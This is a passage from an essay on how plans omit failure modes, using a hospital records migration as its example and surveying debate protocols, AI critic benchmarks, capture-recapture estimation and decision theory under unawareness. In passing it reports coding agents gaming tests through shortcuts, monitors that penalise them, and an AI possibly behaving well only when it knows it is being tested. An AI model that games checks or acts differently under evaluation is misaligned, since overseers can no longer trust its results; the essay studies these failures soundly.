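Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
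4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points by finding wrong estimates and saying whether they are too high or too low. Suppose one of the prover's 100 subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

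Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable, in a sense explained below. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average with not too much more computation. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem caused by the definition of stability.) The extra computation is modest only if the prover uses few subclaims at a time, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is over a billion when *q* is 10.

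Stability measures how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies support a drug, and a review concludes that most of the 60 do. If that conclusion is false, at least ten of the 40 must be wrong, so a critic who checks one of the 40 at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one, and ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all 40 to be right, a single error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 40.

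*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler game. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. If the argument has *d* levels, one debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 debates would give a 99 percent chance of exposing the wrong answer. With ρ = 40, it would take about 295,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do fundamentally better on such arguments.

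Plans tend to have a high ρ because many conditions must all hold. The hospital could lower ρ by designing the plan so that it still works if a few of them fail, for instance by keeping the old system running for another week.

Omissions create a more basic problem for both methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the question is split into subclaims whose correct answers settle the original claim. Li and colleagues likewise assume that people can easily verify that the subclaims settle it. The proofs therefore assume that the list of subclaims is complete, and they don't cover a list that leaves out the cabinets.

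The judge could require the prover to include the coverage claim that nothing else depends on the old system. An estimator that doubted this claim could give it a low probability without naming the cabinets, and the prover would then have to support the claim with evidence such as the print log. This puts the burden of proof on the proposer, as a proof by cases does, but such a strict standard would also reject many good plans.

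### Objections that a judge can't sort

An opponent rewarded for objecting may raise more doubtful omissions than anyone can investigate, as AI reviewers already tend to do. Demski's penalty helps only when the other side can rebut the bad objections. "Some other department may depend on the old system" is hard to rebut because it could be true of almost any hospital. The judge could always require the opponent to name the department, but then an opponent with a sound but general suspicion couldn't raise it.

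Judges also make systematic errors. If most of them believe drug cabinets restock themselves, they will dismiss the objection about the cabinets however many times they hear it, so holding more debates won't help. Training could make things worse, because an opponent that is never rewarded for pointing out a certain kind of omission will learn to stop mentioning it.

One proposed remedy is to let the opponent overrule the judge on a small share of questions, such as 1 percent. The proposer then wins only if its argument would survive that many wrong verdicts. But debaters could steer towards unusual questions on which judges are wrong much more than 1 percent of the time. The judges' error rate is also hard to measure when nobody has the right answers.

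### Do critics find the real flaw?

A critic can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* tests for this with correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts identified the errors in the flawed solutions. AI models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and describe any errors.

The table shows the results for 191 science questions that are hard even for people with graduate training. Experts had reviewed the flawed solutions, and usually revised them, to make sure they could fool a non-expert.

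| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Expert's error identified | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 38% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 58% |

GPT-4o failed to identify the expert's error in at least 45 percent of the flawed solutions it rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. Measuring only its success with flawed solutions would make it seem a much better critic than it was.

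Some of these misses may be disagreements about where an error begins. Even when a later model, o3, was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it agreed with the experts on the first error only 79 percent of the time. Another AI model judged whether each critic's answer matched the expert's.

The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* adds stronger models from 2025. On the science questions, the best score for identifying the error was 69 percent. In another test, models read arguments about whether a computer program worked. The best score for identifying the expert's objection was 77 percent when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but 40 percent when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Human programmers agreed with the experts' objections 26 percent of the time, so part of this difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as the flaw. Still, a wrong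 conclusion seems to help a critic a lot, and a plan with an omission may give no such clue until it fails.

### Do critics fill each other's gaps?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, compared critics that tried to win with critics that tried to help each other. Two AI models discussed whether another model's response contained a mistake, and a judge model decided. In the competitive version, the critics sometimes misrepresented evidence, sounded overconfident or switched to side issues. In the collaborative version, called ColMAD, the researchers told them to add points the other had missed, quote their evidence and look for weaknesses in their own claims.

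The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o-mini also the judge. The responses came from GPT-4 and covered three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking facts and deciding whether questions were answerable. The last two columns average the published F1 and F2 scores over the three tasks, and F2 gives more weight to recall.

| Method | F1 | Faulty responses caught | Flagged responses that were faulty |
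|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.75 | 88% | 65% |
| Competitive debate | 0.61 | 55% | 70% |
| Collaborative debate | 0.76 | 95% | 64% |

Collaboration clearly beat competition here, though the gap depended on the judge. When Llama was the judge, competitive debate scored 0.73. The collaborating critics caught more faulty responses than GPT-4o-mini working alone, but their flags were right slightly less often. The critics may have filled gaps in each other's analysis, or the judge may have become more likely to flag a response. An AI model rated the collaborators' explanations as closer to human ones, which is some evidence that they were finding real mistakes.

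Neither *FindTheFlaws* nor the ColMAD study isolates omissions. *FindTheFlaws* uses errors in written solutions. Some of the mistakes in the ColMAD study may have been omissions, such as a maths problem that didn't meet a requirement, but the scores don't separate them from other errors. The "missing points" in that study are gaps in the other critic's analysis, which need not be gaps in the response under review.

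The choice of critics may matter as much as the rules. Chen, Niu and colleagues used earlier results on the same tasks to calculate how many errors a pair of models would avoid if the judge always sided with whichever was right. Pairing GPT-4 with Llama 2, which comes from a different company, could remove more than 30 percent of the errors, while pairing Llama 2 with its successor Llama 3.1 would remove almost none.

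## When the plan solves the wrong problem

Critics who catch what the others miss may still all take the plan's goal for granted. The goal determines which events count as failures and therefore belong on a list of risks. Our hospital team defined success as getting all the records into the new system, but patients need to get every dose. The table shows how five possible events look under each goal.

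| Event | Failure if every record must arrive? | Failure if no patient may miss a dose? |
|---|---|---|
| The import file is damaged | Yes | Yes |
| Orders written after the export stay in the old system | Yes | Yes |
| The import loses an order for a patient who goes home before the next dose | Yes | No |
| A nurse can't log in at eight o'clock | No | Yes |
| The drug cabinets run low | No | Yes |

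If nothing else can go wrong, a team that lists the first three events has a perfect list for its own goal. For the patients' goal, the list should contain four events but has only two of them, so its recall is 0.5. More reviewers could check the list without finding a gap, and the old system's count of active orders would help them trace a lost order but not a missed dose.

### Errors of the third kind

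Statisticians learn about two kinds of error: seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem.

In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer brought a statistician a list of particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. The engineer explained that the method couldn't measure anything smaller and asked how to estimate the average and spread when the smallest particles are missing. The statistician was busy and handed over an article on that problem. But the numbers were cut-off sizes, not a sample of particles, and the engineer had measured what percentage of the particles was larger than each one. The mistake came to light only because one of the engineer's results fell far outside the range of a table in the article.

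In another case, a geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. Gamma rays made up about 7 percent of the dose from the neutron source, so the geneticist subtracted 7 percent from each neutron dose before handing over the data. The mutations that those gamma rays had caused were still in the data. If *g* and *n* are the mutation rates per unit of gamma and neutron dose, the slope that the statistician calculated for neutrons was really an estimate of

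*n* + (0.07 / 0.93)*g*, or about *n* + 0.075*g*.

The arithmetic was correct, but the geneticist wanted to know *n*.

Kimball blamed poor communication on both sides and thought that few consultants had avoided such errors. Nobody could know how common the errors were, because all the examples are ones that somebody eventually caught.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as a probability, namely how likely it is that people have worked out an answer to a different problem from the one they needed to solve. They proposed to analyse it by representing the problem in a set of basic ways and seeing how that probability changes. The hospital could treat its move as a problem of data, staffing, drug supply or patient care, and see whether the same plan came out best each time. But somebody has to choose the representations,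 and if patient care isn't among them, the comparison can't reveal what the team has missed.

Mitroff later seemed to accept a limit of this sort. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies* (2009), he and Silvers argue that we can never be sure whether we are working on the wrong problem, although there are warning signs.

The philosopher Donald Schön drew a related distinction between solving a problem and setting it. *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983) uses the example of a road. Engineers have established techniques for building one, but somebody must first decide which road to build, and that decision involves a mix of geography, money and politics. The engineers may build the road well and then find that it has destroyed a neighbourhood. In Schön's account, setting the problem means choosing what to pay attention to and what context to see it in, and no technique can make those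 choices.

Schön also describes how professionals protect a way of seeing a problem. They may stop noticing facts that don't fit, or explain a failure away as "personality" or "politics". A hospital team could do the same by recording a missed dose as a nurse's login error, which would leave no faults in its own record of the move.

People can dispute whether a framing is wrong, whereas other omissions are usually easy to recognise once someone names them. Once somebody mentions missed doses, everyone at the hospital will probably agree that they matter more than record counts. But drivers and residents may go on disagreeing about the road after hearing every argument, because they want different things.

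### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science similarly worry that the best explanation on a list may still be a poor one. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives the example of someone who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and whose cheese disappears. This person thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very unlikely, because the list doesn't include a mouse.

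In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected to the rule that we should believe the best available explanation, because it may be only "the best of a bad lot". The best explanation on a list can't be more probable than the chance that the list contains the truth. If that chance is 40 percent, comparing the explanations carefully can't justify more than 40 percent confidence in the best one.

Adding "none of the above" to the list guarantees that it contains the truth. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this option makes no definite predictions, so nobody can judge how well it explains anything. It serves the same purpose as "all other problems" in the fault trees.

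The more promising replies change the rule. Under one version, people accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, although philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". Under another, they conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would have people wait until they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Someone who followed that advice would surely think of the mouse, but could still miss an explanation that isn't easily available.

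Peter Lipton tried to refute the objection. He argued that if scientists can rank theories reliably, the background theories they rely on must be roughly true, so scientists must also be good at coming up with true theories. Dellsén replies that people can rank theories correctly on the evidence they have and still be wrong. Until the 1950s or 1960s, the evidence favoured fixed continents over continental drift, so a geologist who weighed it properly would have ranked the truer theory second.

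### Theories that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists' lists of possible theories are usually incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a very different one that the same evidence supported equally well. Nobody thought of such a rival to Newton's mechanics until much later. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

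One of Stanford's main examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the parents' features directly caused those of their offspring. Darwin didn't consider that something else, which we now call genetic material, might cause both.

The main reply is that Darwin's failure was not a failure of science as a whole, because other scientists found the alternatives he missed fairly soon, and a larger community with more time should find more. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, credits this reply to Forber and Godfrey-Smith. Stanford answers that there may be too many alternatives for any community to exhaust. Ruhmkorff thinks the historical cases can't show this, because they are all theories that scientists later replaced. If scientists are good at comparing theories but bad at thinking of them, nearly every discarded theory will have lost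 to one that nobody had considered, even if today's theories have no serious rivals left.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, likewise argues that the risk depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* (2019) points out that scientists had already thought of the successors to some discarded theories, so the failure isn't always one of imagination.

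### From theories to plans

A hospital that compares three plans that all involve switching off the old system on Saturday may also be choosing the best of three bad plans. Adding "some other plan" to the list won't help, because nobody can assess a plan that hasn't been written.

But some of the philosophers' replies work better for plans than for theories. A theory is supposed to be true, whereas a plan only has to be good enough, and many different plans may be good enough. The hospital can overlook the best possible plan without harming anyone. It can also compare each plan with leaving the old system on for another month, an option it knows well. And if the old system's licence runs out on Sunday, it is useful to know which available plan is best, even if none of them is good.

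The appeal to the scientific community works less well. Biologists had decades to find what Darwin missed, but a project team has weeks and may learn of an overlooked danger only when a patient is harmed.

The bad-lot objection grants that people can rank the options they have, but a team with the wrong goal will rank even those incorrectly. Suppose one plan moves every record on Saturday, while another moves 98 percent of them, keeps the old system running and sends pharmacists round the wards to deal with the rest. The second plan may be much safer, but a team that counts records will choose the first. Inventing more plans won't correct this, because the team will rank those by the same count.

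### Automated checks as stand-ins

Developers of AI coding agents run into this problem whenever they automate a check. They can't read every program an agent writes during training, so they usually run tests and reward the agent when its program passes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every such check is only a stand-in for what people want. People often can't say everything they want until a counterexample exposes something they left out, and they can't list the counterexamples beforehand.

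The team that develops the Qwen models made training tasks from real fixes to public software projects. The tests for each task had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that the tests can distinguish the two versions, but not that they measure what the instructions asked for. Some tests checked features unrelated to the task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo.

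The team built an AI judge to filter out bad tasks. Its best F1 score against human labels was 0.95 for deciding whether the instructions were clear, but 0.81 for deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. It reached 0.81 only when it could also see examples and the original programmers' fix.

Training then widens any gap between the tests and the real aim, because it rewards the agent for exploiting that gap. On three benchmarks, a Qwen model trained without a monitor passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published correction, in about 29 percent of its attempts. With a monitor that penalised these shortcuts during training, the figure fell to 0.6 percent, and passes without a shortcut rose from 40 to 61 percent.

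That is a large improvement, but the monitor also determined what counted as a shortcut, so the figures can't include any kind it didn't recognise. The team expected new kinds to appear and had an AI reviewer look for them throughout training. In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, one of its authors says each successful cheat is information about something people wanted but had never managed to state. A hospital could learn from missed doses in the same way, but the missed doses would harm its patients.

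The team also studied how software engineers at its company responded to a coding assistant. An AI judge classed 20 percent of their replies after the initial request as negative. It attributed 57 percent of those to faulty execution and 21 percent to the assistant misunderstanding the request. Misunderstandings therefore showed up in about 4 percent of replies. That figure includes only misunderstandings the engineers noticed, and an engineer who asked for the wrong thing and got it would probably have been satisfied.

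### Starting from the need

To question a plan's goal, a reviewer can set aside the team's definition of success and ask whom the project is meant to help, what those people need, and how they would notice if it failed. At the hospital, the project is meant to help patients, who need their drugs and would notice a missed dose. The reviewer can then compare these answers with the plan's goal and see that a hospital could meet it while patients went without insulin.

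Kimball similarly recommended continuing to question the researcher about the real problem. In the radiation case, one question about how the geneticist had corrected the doses would have been enough. These cases show that questioning could have caught particular errors, but they do not show how often it works when nobody yet knows there is an error.

Questioning works poorly when everyone has the same background. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how specialists see the same company in terms of their own fields. An industrial engineer, for example, might trace its troubles to the flow of materials. Similarly, four software specialists who ask what the hospital needs may all answer that it needs its records. *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposes a method based on opposing views to reduce errors of the third kind. The hospital could ask a ward nurse to argue that the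 move had failed even though every record arrived, and ask the project manager to argue that it had succeeded.

The new goal may need questioning too. Staff could make sure no patient misses a dose by giving every drug on Friday's list, including those a doctor stopped on Saturday morning.

### Planning before reading the proposal

Another method is to give a reviewer the circumstances but not the draft, and have them write down a goal and a rough plan before reading the team's version. Two sound plans can have different steps, so it is more useful to compare the goals and the questions each author asked first. For example, a nurse might start from the eight o'clock drug round and work backwards to what has to be ready by then. Even if the nurse's plan is worse than the team's in most ways, it may show that the team has been counting the wrong thing.

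Reviewers write first because a draft can narrow their thinking. Psychologists call it "design fixation" when designers stay too close to a solution they have already seen. The fault-tree experiments suggest a similar risk for reviewers, because people who saw a shortened list gave too little weight to what it left out. This evidence for the method is only indirect, since the participants were estimating causes rather than questioning a goal.

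Working separately doesn't guarantee independence. The two antibiotic teams found many different failures, but neither included omitted doses. The two warfarin groups worked from the same diagram and so shared its gaps.

The wording of the assignment can impose a frame in the same way. If the hospital asks a reviewer to "plan the transfer of the medication records," it has given the reviewer the team's goal, even if the reviewer never sees the team's plan. It would be better to tell the reviewer that the hospital is replacing the system its nurses use to give drugs, and let the reviewer decide what has to go right. The same applies to an AI reviewer. Using a second copy of the model that wrote the plan would also give up much of the independence the method needs.

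### How similar projects turned out

A reviewer can also look for hospitals that have already changed systems and ask what happened to their patients, including anything the original plans didn't mention. This gives a small team some of the time and experience that Stanford's critics say the scientific community has.

The evidence here is limited to individual cases, but they are encouraging. A reviewer who had read the VA inspectors' report on misdirected orders, or the English trust's incident reports on omitted doses, would have had good reason to ask about doses before asking about files.

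The reviewer also needs to look at projects that went well. Ruhmkorff's complaint about Stanford's sample applies here, since someone who studies only disasters will find a serious oversight in every case and can't tell which oversights usually matter. Some hospitals may have defined success as a complete transfer and still had no missed doses, perhaps because their nurses kept paper charts that weekend. If so, the hospital could keep paper charts too.

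Comparing projects doesn't help when they all measured success the same way. If twenty hospitals counted only records, their reports could show twenty successful moves and contain nothing about insulin. The reviewer would learn more from documents kept for other reasons, such as incident reports, patients' complaints and the pharmacy's log of emergency deliveries to the wards.

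## Estimating how much is still missing

At some point the hospital has to stop looking for omissions and decide whether to go ahead. Knowing roughly how many are left would help, even if nobody can say what they are. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see all at once, and software engineers have borrowed their solution.

### Counting from the overlap

To estimate how many animals live in an area, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about half of the population. This method is called capture-recapture. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains how to apply it to people who read the same document for defects, with each reader's list counted as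 one catch.

Suppose reviewers A and B study the hospital's plan separately. A finds 12 failure modes, B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B therefore found half of A's failure modes. If those were no easier for B than any others, B should have found about half of everything. B found 10, so there should be about 20 in total. If *N* is the total, then

6 / 12 = 10 / *N*, so *N* = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

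Reviewer A found 12 problems and reviewer B found 10, including 6 that A had also found, so together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. B found half of A's problems. If B also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total and about four remain. A and B don't have to be equally good at finding problems for this estimate to work. But it assumes that B's share of A's problems matches B's share of all problems, and the two lists can't show whether that is true.

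Suppose there are five more failure modes that neither reviewer could have found, including the drug cabinets. The true total is then 25, and nine are still missing. The lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20.

The estimate can also be far too low when every failure mode has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 20 failure modes, ten obvious and ten obscure, and each of two reviewers has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious one and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each reviewer finds ten, and 8.2 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 12, which is roughly how many the two reviewers have already found between them, so the search looks finished when about eight are still missing.

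| Situation | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Five more are invisible to both | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 25 |
| Half are obvious and half obscure | 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 12 | 20 |
| B finds exactly what A finds | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| A adds three false alarms and B adds two others | 15 | 12 | 6 | 30 | 20 |

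Shared training or a shared framing lowers the estimate, because it leads both reviewers to the same failure modes and increases the overlap. False alarms raise the estimate, as does having reviewers specialise in different parts of the plan, which reduces the overlap. For the two antibiotic teams, the formula gives about 147 possible failures, 64 of them on neither list. That figure probably contains errors in both directions, since some entries may have been false alarms and both teams overlooked omitted doses.

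### Tests against known defects

Testing the method requires documents whose defects the researchers already know. Briand and colleagues used eight versions of documents that set out what a program must do, such as run a cash machine or support a satellite. Each contained 15 to 29 defects that had been found during development and put back before the test. Six to eight software professionals at NASA inspected each document. The researchers then combined the inspectors into every possible team of a given size and compared the estimates from six formulas with the true number of defects.

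The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula met the researchers' standard for practical use, which was a typical error within 20 percent and no extreme outliers. The best formula for three inspectors had a median error of −27 percent, and another once gave 15 times the true number of defects. For larger teams, the researchers recommended a formula that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

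A 27 percent error in the estimated total causes a proportionally larger error in the number of failure modes still missing, which is what the hospital cares about. If there are 20 failure modes and the reviewers have found 12, eight are missing. An estimate 27 percent too low puts the total at 14.6 and the number missing at 2.6.

These tests may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the count they treat as true leaves out any defect that nobody ever found.

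In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for planted spelling and grammar errors. They too blame unmet assumptions for low estimates, and they propose a correction based on experience. Briand and colleagues report that estimates were still too low with one version of the correction and too high with another.

The manager can also estimate the total number of omissions by planting some. Suppose the manager deletes ten known precautions from the hospital's plan, and reviewers notice eight of the deletions along with 12 real omissions. If the real omissions are as hard to notice as the planted ones, reviewers have found about 80 percent of them, so there are about 15 in total. But software researchers have argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which would make 15 too low. The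 manager also can't plant an omission that nobody at the hospital has thought of.

Asking inspectors how much they have found may work fairly well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' estimates had a median error of zero. Individual guesses could still be far off, but they weren't too high or too low overall. This is surprising because people in the fault-tree experiments hardly noticed that half a list was missing. Perhaps inspectors estimate better because they have just done the searching themselves.

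### Reviewers that think alike

A hospital could easily get two lists of failure modes by running the same AI model twice. The lists would differ a little because of random variation, but both copies would tend to notice the same things. The large overlap would suggest that few failure modes were still missing, even though it came mostly from the similarity between the reviewers.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the study's measure, the criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers.

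The large overlap doesn't show that the AI reviewers had found most of the problems, because a single AI reviewer raised only 27 percent of the points that a human reviewer did. The limit of five criticisms per paper may have led the AI reviewers to the same obvious ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human counterpart. For estimating what remains, one person and one AI model would probably be a better pair than two AI models.

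*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, although its measure also picks up similar wording.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. These results come from questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about omissions.

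Voting is also a poor way to combine lists when reviewers think alike. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A vote on omissions would discard anything that only one reviewer thought of, so checking each suggestion separately makes more sense.

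Human committees can make this mistake too. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 298 papers that two separate committees had reviewed for NeurIPS, an AI conference. The person who wrote each committee's decision mentioned 56.5 percent of the issues raised by three or more reviewers, but only 5.7 percent of those raised by a single reviewer. Issues that an AI judged correct after checking them against the papers were no more likely to reach the decision than those it judged incorrect.

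### Problems that appear only once

A typical paper in that study had seven or eight reviewers, who together raised about 27 distinct issues. Of these issues, 81 percent were each raised by only one reviewer. When nearly every reviewer brings up something new, another reviewer probably would too.

Liu and colleagues used a version of capture-recapture that turns this into a number. With *m* reviewers, let *f*₁ be the number of issues that exactly one reviewer raised and *f*₂ the number that exactly two raised. The estimated total is

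issues found + ((*m* − 1) / *m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)).

If eight reviewers raise 27 issues, 22 of them once and three twice, the estimated total is about 78. If only two issues had come up exactly twice, it would be 94, so a small change in the counts can shift the estimate a lot. For a typical paper in the study, the estimate was about 90.

Some of those 90 would be false alarms. In the AI check, the published paper clearly contradicted 18 percent of the concrete criticisms, although some authors may have added the missing material after the review. The estimate excludes anything that reviewers of this kind would never raise.

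A related method, Good-Turing estimation, estimates the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind. It is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose a group of hospitals has logged 200 problems from past system changes, and 30 of those problems are each the only one of its kind. Any of the 200 could have happened last, and it would have been new only if it was one of those 30. The chance that the next problem will be new is therefore about 30 in 200, or 15 percent.

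*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate. With *N* independent observations, the estimate is within

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*) / *N*)

of the true chance, with probability at least 1 − *γ*. For 200 problems and 95 percent confidence, that is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee says little more than that the chance is below about one half. With 10,000 problems, the margin falls to about five points. The actual error will often be smaller, but a hospital with a short log shouldn't rely on that.

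An estimate of the chance of running into a new problem can be more useful than an estimate of how many problems are left. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a count of software defects doesn't show how often users will run into them. For example, a hundred defects on a screen that nobody opens may matter less than one on the login page.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when developers can stop testing. After each test, the method updates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee.

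They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, covering 538 kinds of failure. The chance of seeing a new kind started at around 15 percent, and establishing that it had fallen below 10 percent took about 3,000 sessions on average. The guarantee holds only if the tests resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and somebody recognises failures when they happen. A hospital that counted only lost records as failures could test for months without logging a missed dose.

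Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't put an upper limit on the harm from rare, severe failures. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 test sessions.

### Consequences nobody has conceived of

Some decisions have no log to count from. The hospital team had thought of a power cut and was uncertain whether one would happen, but it was unaware of the restocking list. Ordinary decision theory handles uncertainty by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It isn't clear what to do with an outcome that nobody has thought of, since nobody has given it a value or a probability.

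The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have modelled how beliefs should change when people discover a new possibility. Under their rule, people shift some probability to the new possibility but keep the ratios between the old ones unchanged. If the team thought a failed import was twice as likely as a power cut, it should still think so after hearing about the restocking list. In a later model, people also expect to make such discoveries and assign a value to what they haven't yet conceived of.

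The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. If the restocking list shows that nobody has documented what the old system does, a failed import should seem more likely relative to a power cut. They criticize the rule for updating beliefs, but still think people can reason about possibilities they expect to discover.

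DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is more pessimistic about decisions that aim at the best total consequences for everyone, including in the far future. DiGiovanni argues that any single number for the unknown consequences would be arbitrary, so an evaluator should consider every reasonable set of numbers and prefer plan A to plan B only if A comes out ahead under all of them.

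Suppose plan A is 10 points better than plan B on the consequences we know about. If the unknown consequences could shift the difference by at most 3 points either way, A is still better. If they could shift it by as much as 50, we can't tell which plan is better.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect a wide range. First, the possibilities that occur to us aren't a random sample, so we can infer little from them about the rest. People who want to act, for example, may think mostly of reasons to act. Second, even the possibilities we do think of are vague. In one example, research on controlling untrusted AI systems changes the chance of an AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The chance could rise because the research could make AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni made up these figures, but argues that nothing would justify a narrower range.

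DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* against assuming that unknown good and bad consequences cancel out in expectation, because not knowing which way they point doesn't show that they balance exactly. Discovering one unexpected harm should also change what we expect from the consequences we haven't discovered, so any earlier balance would no longer hold.

DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo the further objection that people also lack precise models and overlook things in everyday decisions, yet can still decide sensibly. DiGiovanni accepts that they can when they understand the situation well and have succeeded in similar ones. The important question is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This seems a good answer for the hospital, since many other hospitals have changed record systems. Its implications are less clear for a plan to regulate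 a new technology, where people have limited relevant experience.

The hospital can also compare plans without putting a value on everything it has missed. A danger that would affect both plans equally makes no difference to the choice. The team can reasonably expect more trouble from switching the old system off for good than from keeping it on standby, even if they can't list what else depends on it.

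### Acting on an incomplete list

The hospital can prepare for omissions that it hasn't found. It could start with one ward, keep the old system ready to restart, put three extra days' stock in the drug cabinets, and count missed doses every day.

These precautions guard against different failures. A trial on one ward would probably reveal that nurses can't log in, but it wouldn't reveal the cabinet problem, because the old system would still be running for the other wards and printing the restocking list. The extra stock would keep patients supplied after the full switch, whatever had interrupted the deliveries. It wouldn't help the woman admitted at two, whose orders are missing. Counting missed doses might help her, but only if staff compared the doses given with something other than the new system's incomplete orders. If the count rose, the hospital could restart the old system.

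The VA, for example, introduced its new record system in stages, so most of its hospitals were still on the old one while the hidden queue was misdirecting orders. If they had all switched at once, the queue could have affected many more patients.

But the staged introduction also made another failure possible. The corrupted drug codes caused damage at hospitals that hadn't switched yet, and nobody noticed until more than two years after the first launch. A trial can affect people outside it, and planners may overlook those effects as easily as any others.

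Small trials also tend to miss rare problems. If a danger affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 200 patients has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. Other problems appear only after the trial ends, or only once everyone has switched. An AI system might also behave well during a trial because it recognises that people are testing it.

Restarting the old system doesn't undo harm, so the option is little help if the first sign of an omission is a patient's death. Staff also need to know something is wrong before they restart it, and they won't detect missed doses by counting records.
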